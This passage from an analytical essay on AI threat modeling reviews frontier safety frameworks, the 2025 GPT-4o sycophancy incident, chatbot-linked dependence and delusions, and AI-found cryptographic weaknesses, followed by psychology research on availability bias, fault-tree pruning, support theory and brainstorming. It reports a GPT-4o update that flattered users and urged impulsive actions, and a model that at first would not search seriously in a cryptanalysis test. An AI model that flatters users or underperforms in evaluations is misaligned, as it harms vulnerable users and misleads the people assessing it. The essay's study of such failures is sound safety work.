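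Five months later, Google moved in the other direction and added a critical capability level for manipulation, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The level applies to models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. They wrote that it built on Google's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people, so Google's researchers had studied the threat before the framework had a level for it. They didn't say whether the company had previously considered such a level and decided against it.

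Google and OpenAI both reserve their highest category for severe harm, but within half a year they reached opposite conclusions about manipulation. Neither seems to have overlooked the threat. They either defined severe harm differently or disagreed about how much of it manipulation could cause.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's list in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Legal requirements probably explain the return better than a change of mind, because the EU's code makes this category compulsory and OpenAI still calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is exploratory because the risk area is new, but it had defined four levels for a very similar threat two and a half years earlier. It called those levels speculative at the time, so it may have concluded that they were not good enough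 to reuse.

OpenAI set persuasion aside openly and gave its reasons, so outsiders could dispute the decision. These documents don't show that the decision was wrong. None reports a catastrophe caused by AI persuasion, and the category returned under a law with a much lower threshold for serious harm.

### Dependence and delusions among chatbot users

By December 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* had warned about dependence on chatbots that seem human. Users may credit such a chatbot with empathy or a stable identity and trust it too much, even if they know it is a machine. In an invented example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot replies that it is a fully qualified therapist. The researchers call this an "anticipated risk" and add that its likelihood needs further analysis. A good listing stage would produce entries like this, which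 describe how a harm could happen and leave its likelihood for later.

OpenAI saw early signs of attachment in its own tests of GPT-4o. In its safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company wrote that some testers had used language suggesting they were forming a connection with the model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from the voice mode, "This is our last day together". OpenAI said it intended to study emotional reliance further, and the news site AllSides carried the warning in August 2024. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it mentioned research on emotional well-being only as work it did outside the framework.

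Ten days after the date on that revision, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but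 OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it.

The company therefore made two mistakes after people had listed the threat, and a longer list would not have prevented either. It didn't turn a known concern into a test, and then it gave its testers' unease less weight than measurements that couldn't detect the problem.

Better listing might have helped with another part of the problem. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Listing ways people's use of the product might change could have drawn attention to it sooner.

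The evidence on delusions is thinner. The warnings from 2021 and 2024 concern misplaced trust and attachment, and OpenAI's account from May 2025 mentions mental health only in general terms. Psychiatrists may well have warned earlier that a chatbot could reinforce delusions, and OpenAI's staff may have discussed it. Without an internal document on the question, outsiders can't tell whether the company missed this threat or set it aside.

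OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that it was adding both subjects to its standard safety tests. It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users (150,000 per 100 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% (70,000 per 100 million) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms.

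OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that GPT-5's score on the new test for emotional reliance rose from 51% in the August version to 98% in the October version. Its score on the new mental health test rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI chose hard cases for these tests, so the scores don't describe ordinary conversations. Even so, such a large improvement in seven weeks suggests that the company could have made progress earlier if it had measured the problem.

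In December 2025, a group of state attorneys general asked AI companies for clear policies on delusional or overly agreeable chatbot behaviour and for more safety testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October. The eight states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it can reinforce delusional thinking, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

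These are allegations, but one bears directly on the classification. When it announced its suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. If the suits make internal documents public, outsiders may learn which harms staff had listed and who set them aside.

The wording of the frameworks would not have settled whether they covered a chatbot that draws a user into a delusion. OpenAI's 2023 definition of persuasion included convincing people to change their beliefs, which could describe such a chatbot. But its examples were elections, scams and espionage, and its "Critical" level required a model that could persuade almost anyone, whereas a chatbot can do great harm to a few vulnerable people. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework had no persuasion category and set a high bar for severe harm. The 2026 document defines harmful manipulation as "strategic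 distortion of human behavior", but flattery that emerges by accident in training is not obviously strategic. Google's manipulation level depends on somebody misusing the model.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly on 5 December that researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet during the companies' own tests of unreleased models. The companies described no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they now plan to move their own systems to newer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

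OpenAI's frameworks covered this threat only in general terms. The 2023 version defined cyber risk as the use of a model to disrupt the "confidentiality, integrity, and/or availability" of computer systems, which would include breaking encryption. But the thresholds in all three OpenAI documents concern attacks on computer systems and the exploitation of their vulnerabilities, and none mentions cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption. The difference matters because a programmer can patch a coding error in one product, while a flaw in the mathematics affects every product that relies on it.

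It is therefore unclear whether this threat counts as listed. In hindsight, almost any attack on a computer fits under "cybersecurity", so the label doesn't prove that anyone had thought of this particular route to harm, or that a tester following the thresholds would have looked for it.

The earliest specific warning found is Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026. The model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours to develop and cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither result affected a system in use, but Anthropic asked how researchers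 should react if a model found a weakness that did.

The December statement came four months later. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic was looking ahead in July or had already found something more serious.

The AES work also shows how testing can wrongly rule out a threat. In its first runs, the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find and would not search seriously. It found the attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. An evaluator who accepted the first result would have recorded that the model lacked the capability.

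Anthropic and OpenAI say they deliberately test their models' cryptographic skill, to learn what the models can do before releasing them and to give defenders time. OpenAI's August warning about Astra shows that the company was already alert to cyber risks. On the public evidence, this looks more like successful testing than an overlooked risk, though the documents don't show who first thought to test for it.

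### Hindsight and missing cases

The warnings about dependence stand out now because of what happened later, but at the time they were among many others. Suppose that a company's staff raised 100 concerns of similar weight and that three of them later led to serious harm. If the company had set all 100 aside, it would have been right about 97, but people would remember the other three. A critic who called this bad ranking would have to show that the company could have identified those three in advance, or that they did enough harm to justify working on all 100.

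Memorable cases also come from companies that publish a lot. OpenAI's mistakes with sycophancy are easy to study because it described them, while a more secretive company could have made the same ones without outsiders finding out. A threat that nobody has listed and that hasn't yet caused harm can't appear in a collection like this. Successes are hard to count too, since a company that lists a threat, ranks it highly and prevents the harm may have nothing to announce. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate the share of threats that companies list or the share that survive ranking, the two figures missing from the earlier arithmetic.

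A threat's absence from a safety framework also doesn't prove that it was neglected. OpenAI writes that its wider safety work covers many harms that don't meet the framework's threshold, and it was testing answers about suicide before it added emotional reliance to its tests. Researchers were already studying sycophancy in April 2025, and there was a written rule against it, but nothing in the release process required OpenAI to stop the update.

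## Why do people overlook threats and think their list complete?

Company documents can't show which threats nobody thought of. Psychologists can study such oversights in experiments, where they know the right answer or can remove part of it and see whether anyone notices. Their results suggest that people treat the examples they can think of, or see on the page, as a fair sample of everything there is.

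### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people estimate how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but it fails when examples are memorable for some other reason.

In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask". Paying people for correct answers made no difference. In another study, participants heard a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of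 99 people wrongly chose the one with the famous names.

People are good at judging how much they can recall. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across categories, the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers people actually produced. An expert who thinks after ten minutes that she can recall no more threats is therefore probably right, but that is weak evidence about how many she has missed.

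The paper also discusses one-off events, which people judge by imagining how they might happen because there are no examples to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that one compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others, and that people imagine simple scenarios in which few things change at once. They also suspected that people assume an opponent is less imaginative than they are, which may be why a mediocre chess player finds new possibilities after switching sides. These ideas would matter to anyone imagining how attackers might use an AI model, but the paper's experiments did not test them.

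Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied judgements of real dangers. They told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked for the annual deaths from 40 other causes. They also counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975. The table gives five of the causes, with the average estimates of 39 people. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme answers.)

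| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

The participants underestimated most of the common causes of death, including homicide, and put them in the wrong order. They thought homicide killed about four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes killed twice as many as homicide. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that, with actual death rates held constant, their estimates correlated strongly with the deaths reported in two newspapers (0.89 and 0.85). The paper cautions that newspapers may follow their readers' concerns as well as shape them.

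Warning people about availability bias did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed 29 people comparisons that participants in an earlier experiment had badly misjudged, explained how publicity and memorable examples could have caused the errors, and asked for better answers. About 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% among 27 people who received no explanation. A similar warning at the start of a threat modeling workshop would probably help just as little.

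The participants' estimates rose strongly with the actual numbers, so they weren't just guessing. The experiment also gave them the list of causes, so it tested something closer to ranking than to listing. But if experts silently rank threats when they are supposed to be listing them, the same errors will affect which threats they mention.

### A fault tree with missing branches

In the most relevant experiment, from 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. Most of these divided into more specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals. A seventh category, "all other problems",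 had nothing listed under it.

Some students saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might not start, with three main branches removed. All the students read that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each. The removed causes would still stop cars from starting, so the estimate for "all other problems" should have risen by their whole share.

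The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table uses the figures Slovic and colleagues report. The last column is the rise in "all other problems" as a share of the rise needed to account for every missing cause.

| Group | Branches removed | Estimate for "all other problems" | Estimate needed to include the missing causes | Share of missing causes accounted for |
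|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Students attributed most of the failures from the removed branches to the branches they could still see. Those who saw the full tree blamed the battery for 26% of failures, while those who saw the first pruned tree blamed it for 43%. A second study found the same pattern, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely.

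Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics accounted for 41% of the missing causes and students with the same tree for only 16%. But both groups of mechanics were small, and even with their experience, the mechanics left more than half of the missing causes unaccounted for.

The experiment shows that estimates depend heavily on what somebody chose to draw. It does not show whose estimates were most accurate, because it compared the groups' estimates with each other and not with records of real breakdowns.

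### Why the missing branches go unnoticed

Researchers call this effect pruning bias and have proposed several explanations for it. Fischhoff and his colleagues favoured the availability explanation, that people don't think of causes they can't see. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested that explanation alongside two others in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

Ambiguity is one possible explanation. Some causes fit under more than one heading, so people can file a cause from a missing branch under one that remains. For example, the original tree mentions cold weather under both the battery and the engine, so someone who sees no battery branch may attribute a failure on a cold morning to the engine instead of "all other problems". Another possible explanation is credibility, since people may reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram included every major cause.

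Russo and Kolzow separately observed how people thought of causes and how people sorted those causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind and that ambiguity made the problem worse. They also varied the credibility of the story they told about the tree, and found that credibility explained none of the effect. If this holds for AI, people could underestimate the threats missing from a company's list even if they don't especially trust the company.

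Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested a different explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal chance and then adjust too little for what they know. With seven categories, each starts at 1/7, so three branches and "all other problems" together start at 4/7, or 57%. Removing those three branches leaves four categories, so "all other problems" starts at 25%, although it now has to cover everything those four categories covered before. Students' estimates for these causes fell from 47% to 14% with one pruned tree and from 61% to 23% with the other, which is the direction the explanation predicts. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts showed it. They also concluded that the earlier explanations could not fully account for the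 bias.

Availability and equal starting chances could both distort people's estimates. If people only fail to recall missing threats, a longer list should make their estimates more accurate. But if they also spread probability evenly over the categories, splitting a minor threat into three entries will make it seem more likely than it is.

Asking people to think of more causes before they estimate has had mixed results as a remedy. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which it partly reduced availability bias, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports one in which it had the opposite effect. People who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to come up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were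 rare. In further experiments, people who knew less about the subject relied on this feeling of difficulty, while people who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled.

A long session of listing threats might therefore produce more of them but also make less expert participants more confident that few remain. A company shouldn't end the session just because participants feel they have finished.

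### How complete people think their own lists are

Participants in the fault-tree experiments were given a list, but Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied people who had to make their own. In one task, participants learned which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The researchers used university records to work out how likely each major was. Participants left out plausible majors and overestimated the chance that their list contained the right one.

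In a study published in 1982, Tom Mehle, a member of the group, gave descriptions of faulty cars to experienced mechanics and novices. Both produced incomplete lists of possible causes and were too confident that their lists were complete. Mehle's task was closer to threat modeling than the fault-tree task was, because nobody gave the participants a misleading diagram.

In a 1987 paper, Gettys and three colleagues compared individuals' ideas for solving practical problems, such as the shortage of parking at their university, with a pooled list from many people. Individuals typically missed many of the good options on the pooled list. The comparison probably understates how much people miss, because a pooled list can't include options that nobody suggested. It also suggests that collecting lists from several people is an easy way to find more options, although people may do worse when they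 list ideas together than when they work separately.

Professionals have overlooked causes of failure when much more was at stake. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Its designers had not separated the electrical cables for its safety systems, so a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. Like the AI cases, this example can't show how often people overlook such causes.

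### Support theory

In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which accounts for many of these results with one formula. They argued that people judge the probability of a description of an event, not of the event itself. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that description A is true rather than description B is

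P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. If A has three times as much support as B, people give it a probability of 75%.

The theory's other main assumption concerns unpacking, which means replacing a broad description with a list of its parts. If A consists of the parts A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Unpacking a category, or naming its parts, can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make the ones they remembered seem more important. It should therefore raise the category's judged probability or leave it unchanged. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students gave a 58% chance that a random death was from natural causes. When other students separately judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, their estimates added up to 73%.

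The same arithmetic applies to AI threats. Suppose a company asks an expert which kind of misuse will cause the next severe AI-related incident. She considers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "other AI misuse". If their support is, say, 5, 3 and 2, she gives "other AI misuse" a probability of 2/10, or 20%.

Now suppose that the company replaces the last category with four entries:

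| Category | Support | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 5 | 42% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 3 | 25% |
| Large-scale fraud | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Surveillance of political opponents | 1 | 8% |
| Election interference | 1 | 8% |
| Any other misuse | 0.5 | 4% |

The last four rows cover exactly what "other AI misuse" covered before. Their combined support has doubled from 2 to 4, and their combined probability has risen from 20% to 33%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the world. The theory doesn't settle whether 20% or 33% is the better estimate, because support measures how convincing something seems rather than how likely it is.

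Doctors show the same effect. In a 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier, Koehler, Tversky and a colleague, doctors read about a patient with abdominal pain. One group estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. Another group's list named three more diagnoses. That group gave the three new diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

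### When unpacking lowers the estimate

Steven Sloman and his colleagues showed in 2004 that unpacking can also reduce an estimate, which support theory rules out. They asked some people for the probability that a death was from "disease", and others for the probability that it was from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or "any other disease". The second group gave lower estimates, probably because these less typical examples drew attention away from heart disease and cancer. When the examples were typical, unpacking had little effect.

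Suppose the company in the invented example had instead written "forged antiques, fake restaurant reviews or any other AI misuse". If this weak description had a support of only 1, its probability would fall from 20% to 1/9, or 11%. An "other" box with two poorly chosen examples could therefore be worse than one with no examples.

### Short lists of AI threats

Someone who works every day with OpenAI's three tracked categories or the EU's four specified risks is in much the same position as the students given the pruned tree. Going by the experiments, this person will overestimate how much of the total danger the list covers. A short list could also make severe harm from AI seem less likely overall, just as the pruned trees made starting failures seem less likely.

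Uneven detail could also distort the ranking. If Anthropic spells out eight pathways for misalignment but gives another threat one vague line, support theory predicts that misalignment will seem more likely, even if the evidence for both is equally strong. The extra detail may be justified, since companies study what worries them most. But anyone comparing the two threats should first describe them at a similar level of detail, with strong examples of each.

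These predictions are plausible but untested for AI, because the experiments were about letters, cars, deaths and medical diagnoses. Participants also usually worked alone for a short time without looking anything up, whereas a company can spend months on a threat model and consult specialists. The extra time and expertise should help, unless the specialists have all read the same published frameworks and so miss the same branches. Greater knowledge reduced the bias in several experiments, but nobody has experience with the newest AI models comparable to a mechanic's 15 years with cars.

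Even if the "other" category has a high probability, it may deserve little testing from a company if most of the harms in it are mild or if other organizations are better placed to prevent them. The fault-tree studies also measured people's estimates but not their decisions. An evaluator who gave "other" too low a probability might still agree to investigate a new threat when a colleague described it.

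Researchers could test the main prediction with a simple experiment. They could randomly divide evaluators into two groups and ask them to estimate what share of severe AI harm over the next five years is likely to come from each item on a list. One group's list would contain OpenAI's three tracked categories and "everything else". The other group's list would also include several further threats. If the second group attributed a much larger share of the harm to threats outside the three categories, the evaluators' estimates would depend on the list, as the mechanics' did.

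## Does postponing judgement produce more and better ideas?

People leave a lot off their lists without noticing, and Osborn's remedy was to withhold criticism until the listing is over. Psychologists have tested this since the late 1950s, and their results concern three claims that are easy to confuse: that judging ideas during listing suppresses them, that talking in a group suppresses them, and that more ideas means better ones. The case for a listing stage without criticism depends mainly on the first claim, which has the most mixed support. The evidence against listing ideas aloud in a group is much stronger.

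### Banning criticism

In 1959, Arnold Meadow, Sidney Parnes and Hayne Reese asked students to think of uses for a broom and a wire coat hanger. Under one set of instructions, the researchers told the students to write down every idea without evaluating it. Under another, they asked only for good ideas and threatened a penalty for bad ones. The students produced significantly more good ideas, meaning unusual and useful ones, when they held back judgement.

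This comparison favored Osborn, because few meetings penalize people for a bad idea. *Effects of variations in test direction on originality test response* (Gerlach, Schutz and colleagues, 1964) raised the possibility that such results came from the wording of the test's directions and not from brainstorming itself.

Other researchers compared groups given Osborn's rules with groups given none. *The "Rules" of Brainstorming* (Feinberg and Nemeth, 2008) reports that the groups with rules have mostly done better. But Osborn's rules also ask for as many ideas as possible and welcome wild ones, so a group might do better because it is aiming for a long list, whether or not anyone criticizes.

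*The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) separated these effects. Groups of five students had 20 minutes to suggest ways of reducing traffic congestion, with one student in each group only taking notes. There were 52 groups in Berkeley, all women, and 39 in Paris, mostly women. Some groups received no advice. Others were told to aim for many solutions, speak freely and not criticize anyone's ideas. The rest received the same advice, except that they were told to debate and even criticize ideas.

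Across both countries, groups encouraged to debate and criticize produced more ideas than groups given no advice, by about 0.9 standard deviations, estimated from the reported test statistics. Groups told not to criticize beat those given no advice by about 0.5, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The debate groups beat the groups told not to criticize by about 0.3, which could easily be chance. This lead became statistically significant only when the researchers added the ideas that participants wrote down privately afterwards.

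The researchers counted the ideas but did not rate them or report how much the groups actually criticized each other. Feinberg and Nemeth rated ideas in a follow-up with 141 students, who discussed traffic in groups of three. Telling groups to criticize, or not to criticize, made no significant difference to the number of ideas, their average creativity or the creativity of the best three. Groups given the advice as suggestions scored higher on both creativity measures than groups given it as rules, but neither differed significantly from groups given no advice.

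Disagreement may also help teams at work. *Task conflict and team creativity* (2012), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes research by Jiing-Lih Farh, Cynthia Lee and Crystal Farh, who found that moderate disagreement about the task was associated with more creativity when the disagreement came early in a project.

These results weaken the case for banning criticism, but not for separating listing from ranking. In both traffic experiments, a note-taker who stayed out of the discussion wrote down every suggestion, including any that the others criticized. In threat modeling, the main danger of early criticism is that ideas go unrecorded. A group could allow debate during the listing stage if it prohibited removing entries.

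### The fear of being judged

Expecting to be judged may hinder idea generation more than open debate does. In *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) asked 36 psychology students in Tübingen, Germany, to work alone and suggest ideas, such as ways to improve television entertainment programmes. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas for quality and originality. Others believed that psychology classes would watch a recording. Both groups averaged about 26 ideas per topic in 15 minutes, compared with about 47 for students who expected neither.

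Output fell by about 45% for both controversial and uncontroversial topics, although the researchers had expected the fear of judgement to matter mainly for controversial ones, such as how to reduce the number of foreign workers in Germany.

Not every experiment has found this effect. Maginn and Harris used hidden judges in 1980 and saw no significant drop. In a 1969 experiment, Collaros and Anderson told each member of some groups that all the others had experience of brainstorming groups. These groups produced fewer ideas than groups told nothing about experience, and their members reported feeling more inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe, who discuss this experiment, suggest that people may hold back among experienced members because they think the group doesn't need them. Whatever the reason, a junior employee among biosecurity specialists might keep quiet too.

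Pooling ideas may reduce the fear of being judged. In another experiment with 64 students, Diehl and Stroebe told some to expect separate assessment of each person's output, and others to expect assessment only of the combined output of four people. Among students working alone, the threat of judges and an audience reduced the combined output of four people from 102 ideas to 66 when they expected separate assessment, but only from 82 to 78 when they expected their ideas to be pooled.

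These four figures are rough, because each averages only two groups of four people, but they still suggest a trade-off. People who expected their ideas to be counted individually worked harder when they did not fear being judged on quality, perhaps because nobody could leave the work to others. A company could ask each expert for a list of a set length, which encourages effort, and then remove the names before anyone discusses the entries.

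### Waiting to speak

Groups lose many more ideas through conversation itself. Taylor, Berry and Block found this in 1958, in the first test of Osborn's claim that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. They asked men at Yale to brainstorm for 12 minutes. Forty-eight worked in groups of four and another 48 worked alone, according to The Aquila Report's *Groupthink*. They then combined the lists of the men who had worked alone into sets of four, called nominal groups, and counted repeated ideas once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups.

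Diehl and Stroebe listed 22 experiments of this kind, and nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference. Some participants were professionals. *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples* (Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad, 1963) tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the company now called 3M. The scientists and the advertising staff also produced more ideas when they worked separately.

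People in a group might make less effort because others will share the credit and the work. To test this, Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 schoolboys how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Real groups of four averaged 32 ideas when the boys expected individual assessment and 24 when they expected only a group total. Nominal groups averaged 84 and 65 under the same conditions. Expecting individual assessment increased output, but real groups still produced far fewer ideas than nominal groups.

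The researchers then tested production blocking, the effect of having to wait while somebody else speaks. They divided 60 students into sets of four and asked them for ways to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some students sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member of their set was speaking. Some of these students had to stay silent until every light was off, while others could ignore the lights.

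| Arrangement | Had to wait for others | Could hear others | Different ideas per set of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, with earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, obeying the lights, without earphones | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, ignoring the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Working alone, without lights | No | No | 106 |

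Waiting roughly halved the output, even for students who could not hear anyone else. These students had no reason to fear the others' criticism and no conversation to distract them. Lack of time doesn't explain the result, because talk filled only 73% of the session when students met in one room. Each arrangement had only three sets of four students, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the gap between waiting and not waiting is very large.

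In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one. On this view, a participant who is trying to remember one threat until the chair calls on her is not thinking of other threats.

Mullen, Johnson and Salas favoured a different explanation, social pressure, in their 1991 meta-analysis of earlier experiments. They confirmed that real groups do worse than nominal groups in the quantity and quality of their ideas. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. In their view, social pressures predicted this pattern well, and taking turns predicted it only marginally.

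The German researchers published a criticism of this analysis, and their experiment with the lights is better evidence that waiting can cause a large loss. It changed one thing at a time, whereas the experiments in a meta-analysis can differ in many ways. But social pressure could still add to the loss, especially when a senior manager is watching. Both explanations support having people write down their ideas separately before they meet.

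Improving group discussion seems to help less than having people generate ideas alone. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl conclude that even the most successful ways of reducing production blocking had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* reviews three decades of this research and examines why groups perform poorly.

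Participants often don't notice the loss. Stroebe and Diehl attribute the persistent belief in group discussion to an "illusion of group effectivity". In a 2003 experiment, nominal groups of four outperformed face-to-face groups, yet members of both thought that group brainstorming was more effective. A company therefore can't judge a threat modeling workshop by asking whether participants found it productive.

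### More ideas and better ideas

A longer list has more chances of containing an excellent idea. If each idea independently has a probability p of being excellent, the probability that a list of n ideas contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, if 5% of ideas are excellent, a list of 12 has a 46% chance of containing at least one excellent idea, and a list of 28 has a 76% chance. The gain will be smaller if people have their best ideas early, or if their later ideas are variations on earlier ones.

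In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) tested whether generating more ideas makes the best one better. They asked 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania to invent sports products and products for student rooms. Every student worked in groups of four under both a team arrangement, in which the group spent 30 minutes together, and a hybrid arrangement, in which members spent 10 minutes alone and then 20 minutes together. Then 41 business students rated the commercial value of the ideas from 1 to 10, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

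| | Team | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 11.8 | 28.5 |
| Average commercial value | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Average likelihood of purchase | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Commercial value of the top five ideas | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Likelihood of purchase of the top five ideas | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The hybrid groups' lead was about three times as large for their top five ideas as for their average idea. Longer lists would help produce this pattern, since a list of 28 ideas is more likely to contain five good ones than a list of 12. However, the students were poor at recognizing which of their ideas were best, which is a problem for the ranking stage.

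The finding about the best ideas changed between drafts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes a January 2008 version of the paper, in which ordinary teams consistently produced both the very best idea and the very worst. The published paper found the opposite about the best ideas and no clear difference in how much quality varied. In both versions, the hybrid groups had more ideas and better ones on average, so these two findings deserve more confidence.

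The experiment did not test deferred judgement, though it is sometimes relevant to arguments for it. Students in the hybrid arrangement ranked their own ideas after the first ten minutes, a third of the way through, before the group went on to think of more. They did better even though they had stopped to judge their ideas, probably because they had spent time working alone.

Other experiments link the number of ideas to the number of good ones. Among the schoolboys Diehl and Stroebe studied, the correlation was 0.82, although average originality and feasibility barely changed. Nominal groups averaged 6 to 13 good ideas, compared with 2 or 3 for real groups. In *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe note the same strong link in earlier research, but add that producing more ideas had not led people to select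 better ones.

For a company that needs broad coverage, 12 different kinds of threat may be more useful than 28 ways of stealing passwords. The experimenters removed repeated ideas but counted variations on a theme separately, so the totals may exaggerate how much broader the longer lists were.

### How examples narrow the search

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith showed that an example can narrow people's ideas without reducing their number, an effect they called design fixation. They gave engineering students and professional engineers design problems, such as a bicycle rack for a car or a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants also saw an example design with obvious faults. These participants produced about as many designs as the others, but their designs shared more features with the example, including the faults. Some copied the straw from the example coffee cup, although the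 instructions ruled out straws.

In a discussion, each suggestion can act as an example for the next. Girotra and colleagues compared features such as the type of product and its main benefit, and found that consecutive ideas were slightly more alike in teams than in hybrid groups. Ideas that resembled the previous one were no better than others, and by one measure they were worse, although Osborn encouraged people to build on each other's ideas. Groups that did this more did not produce more ideas.

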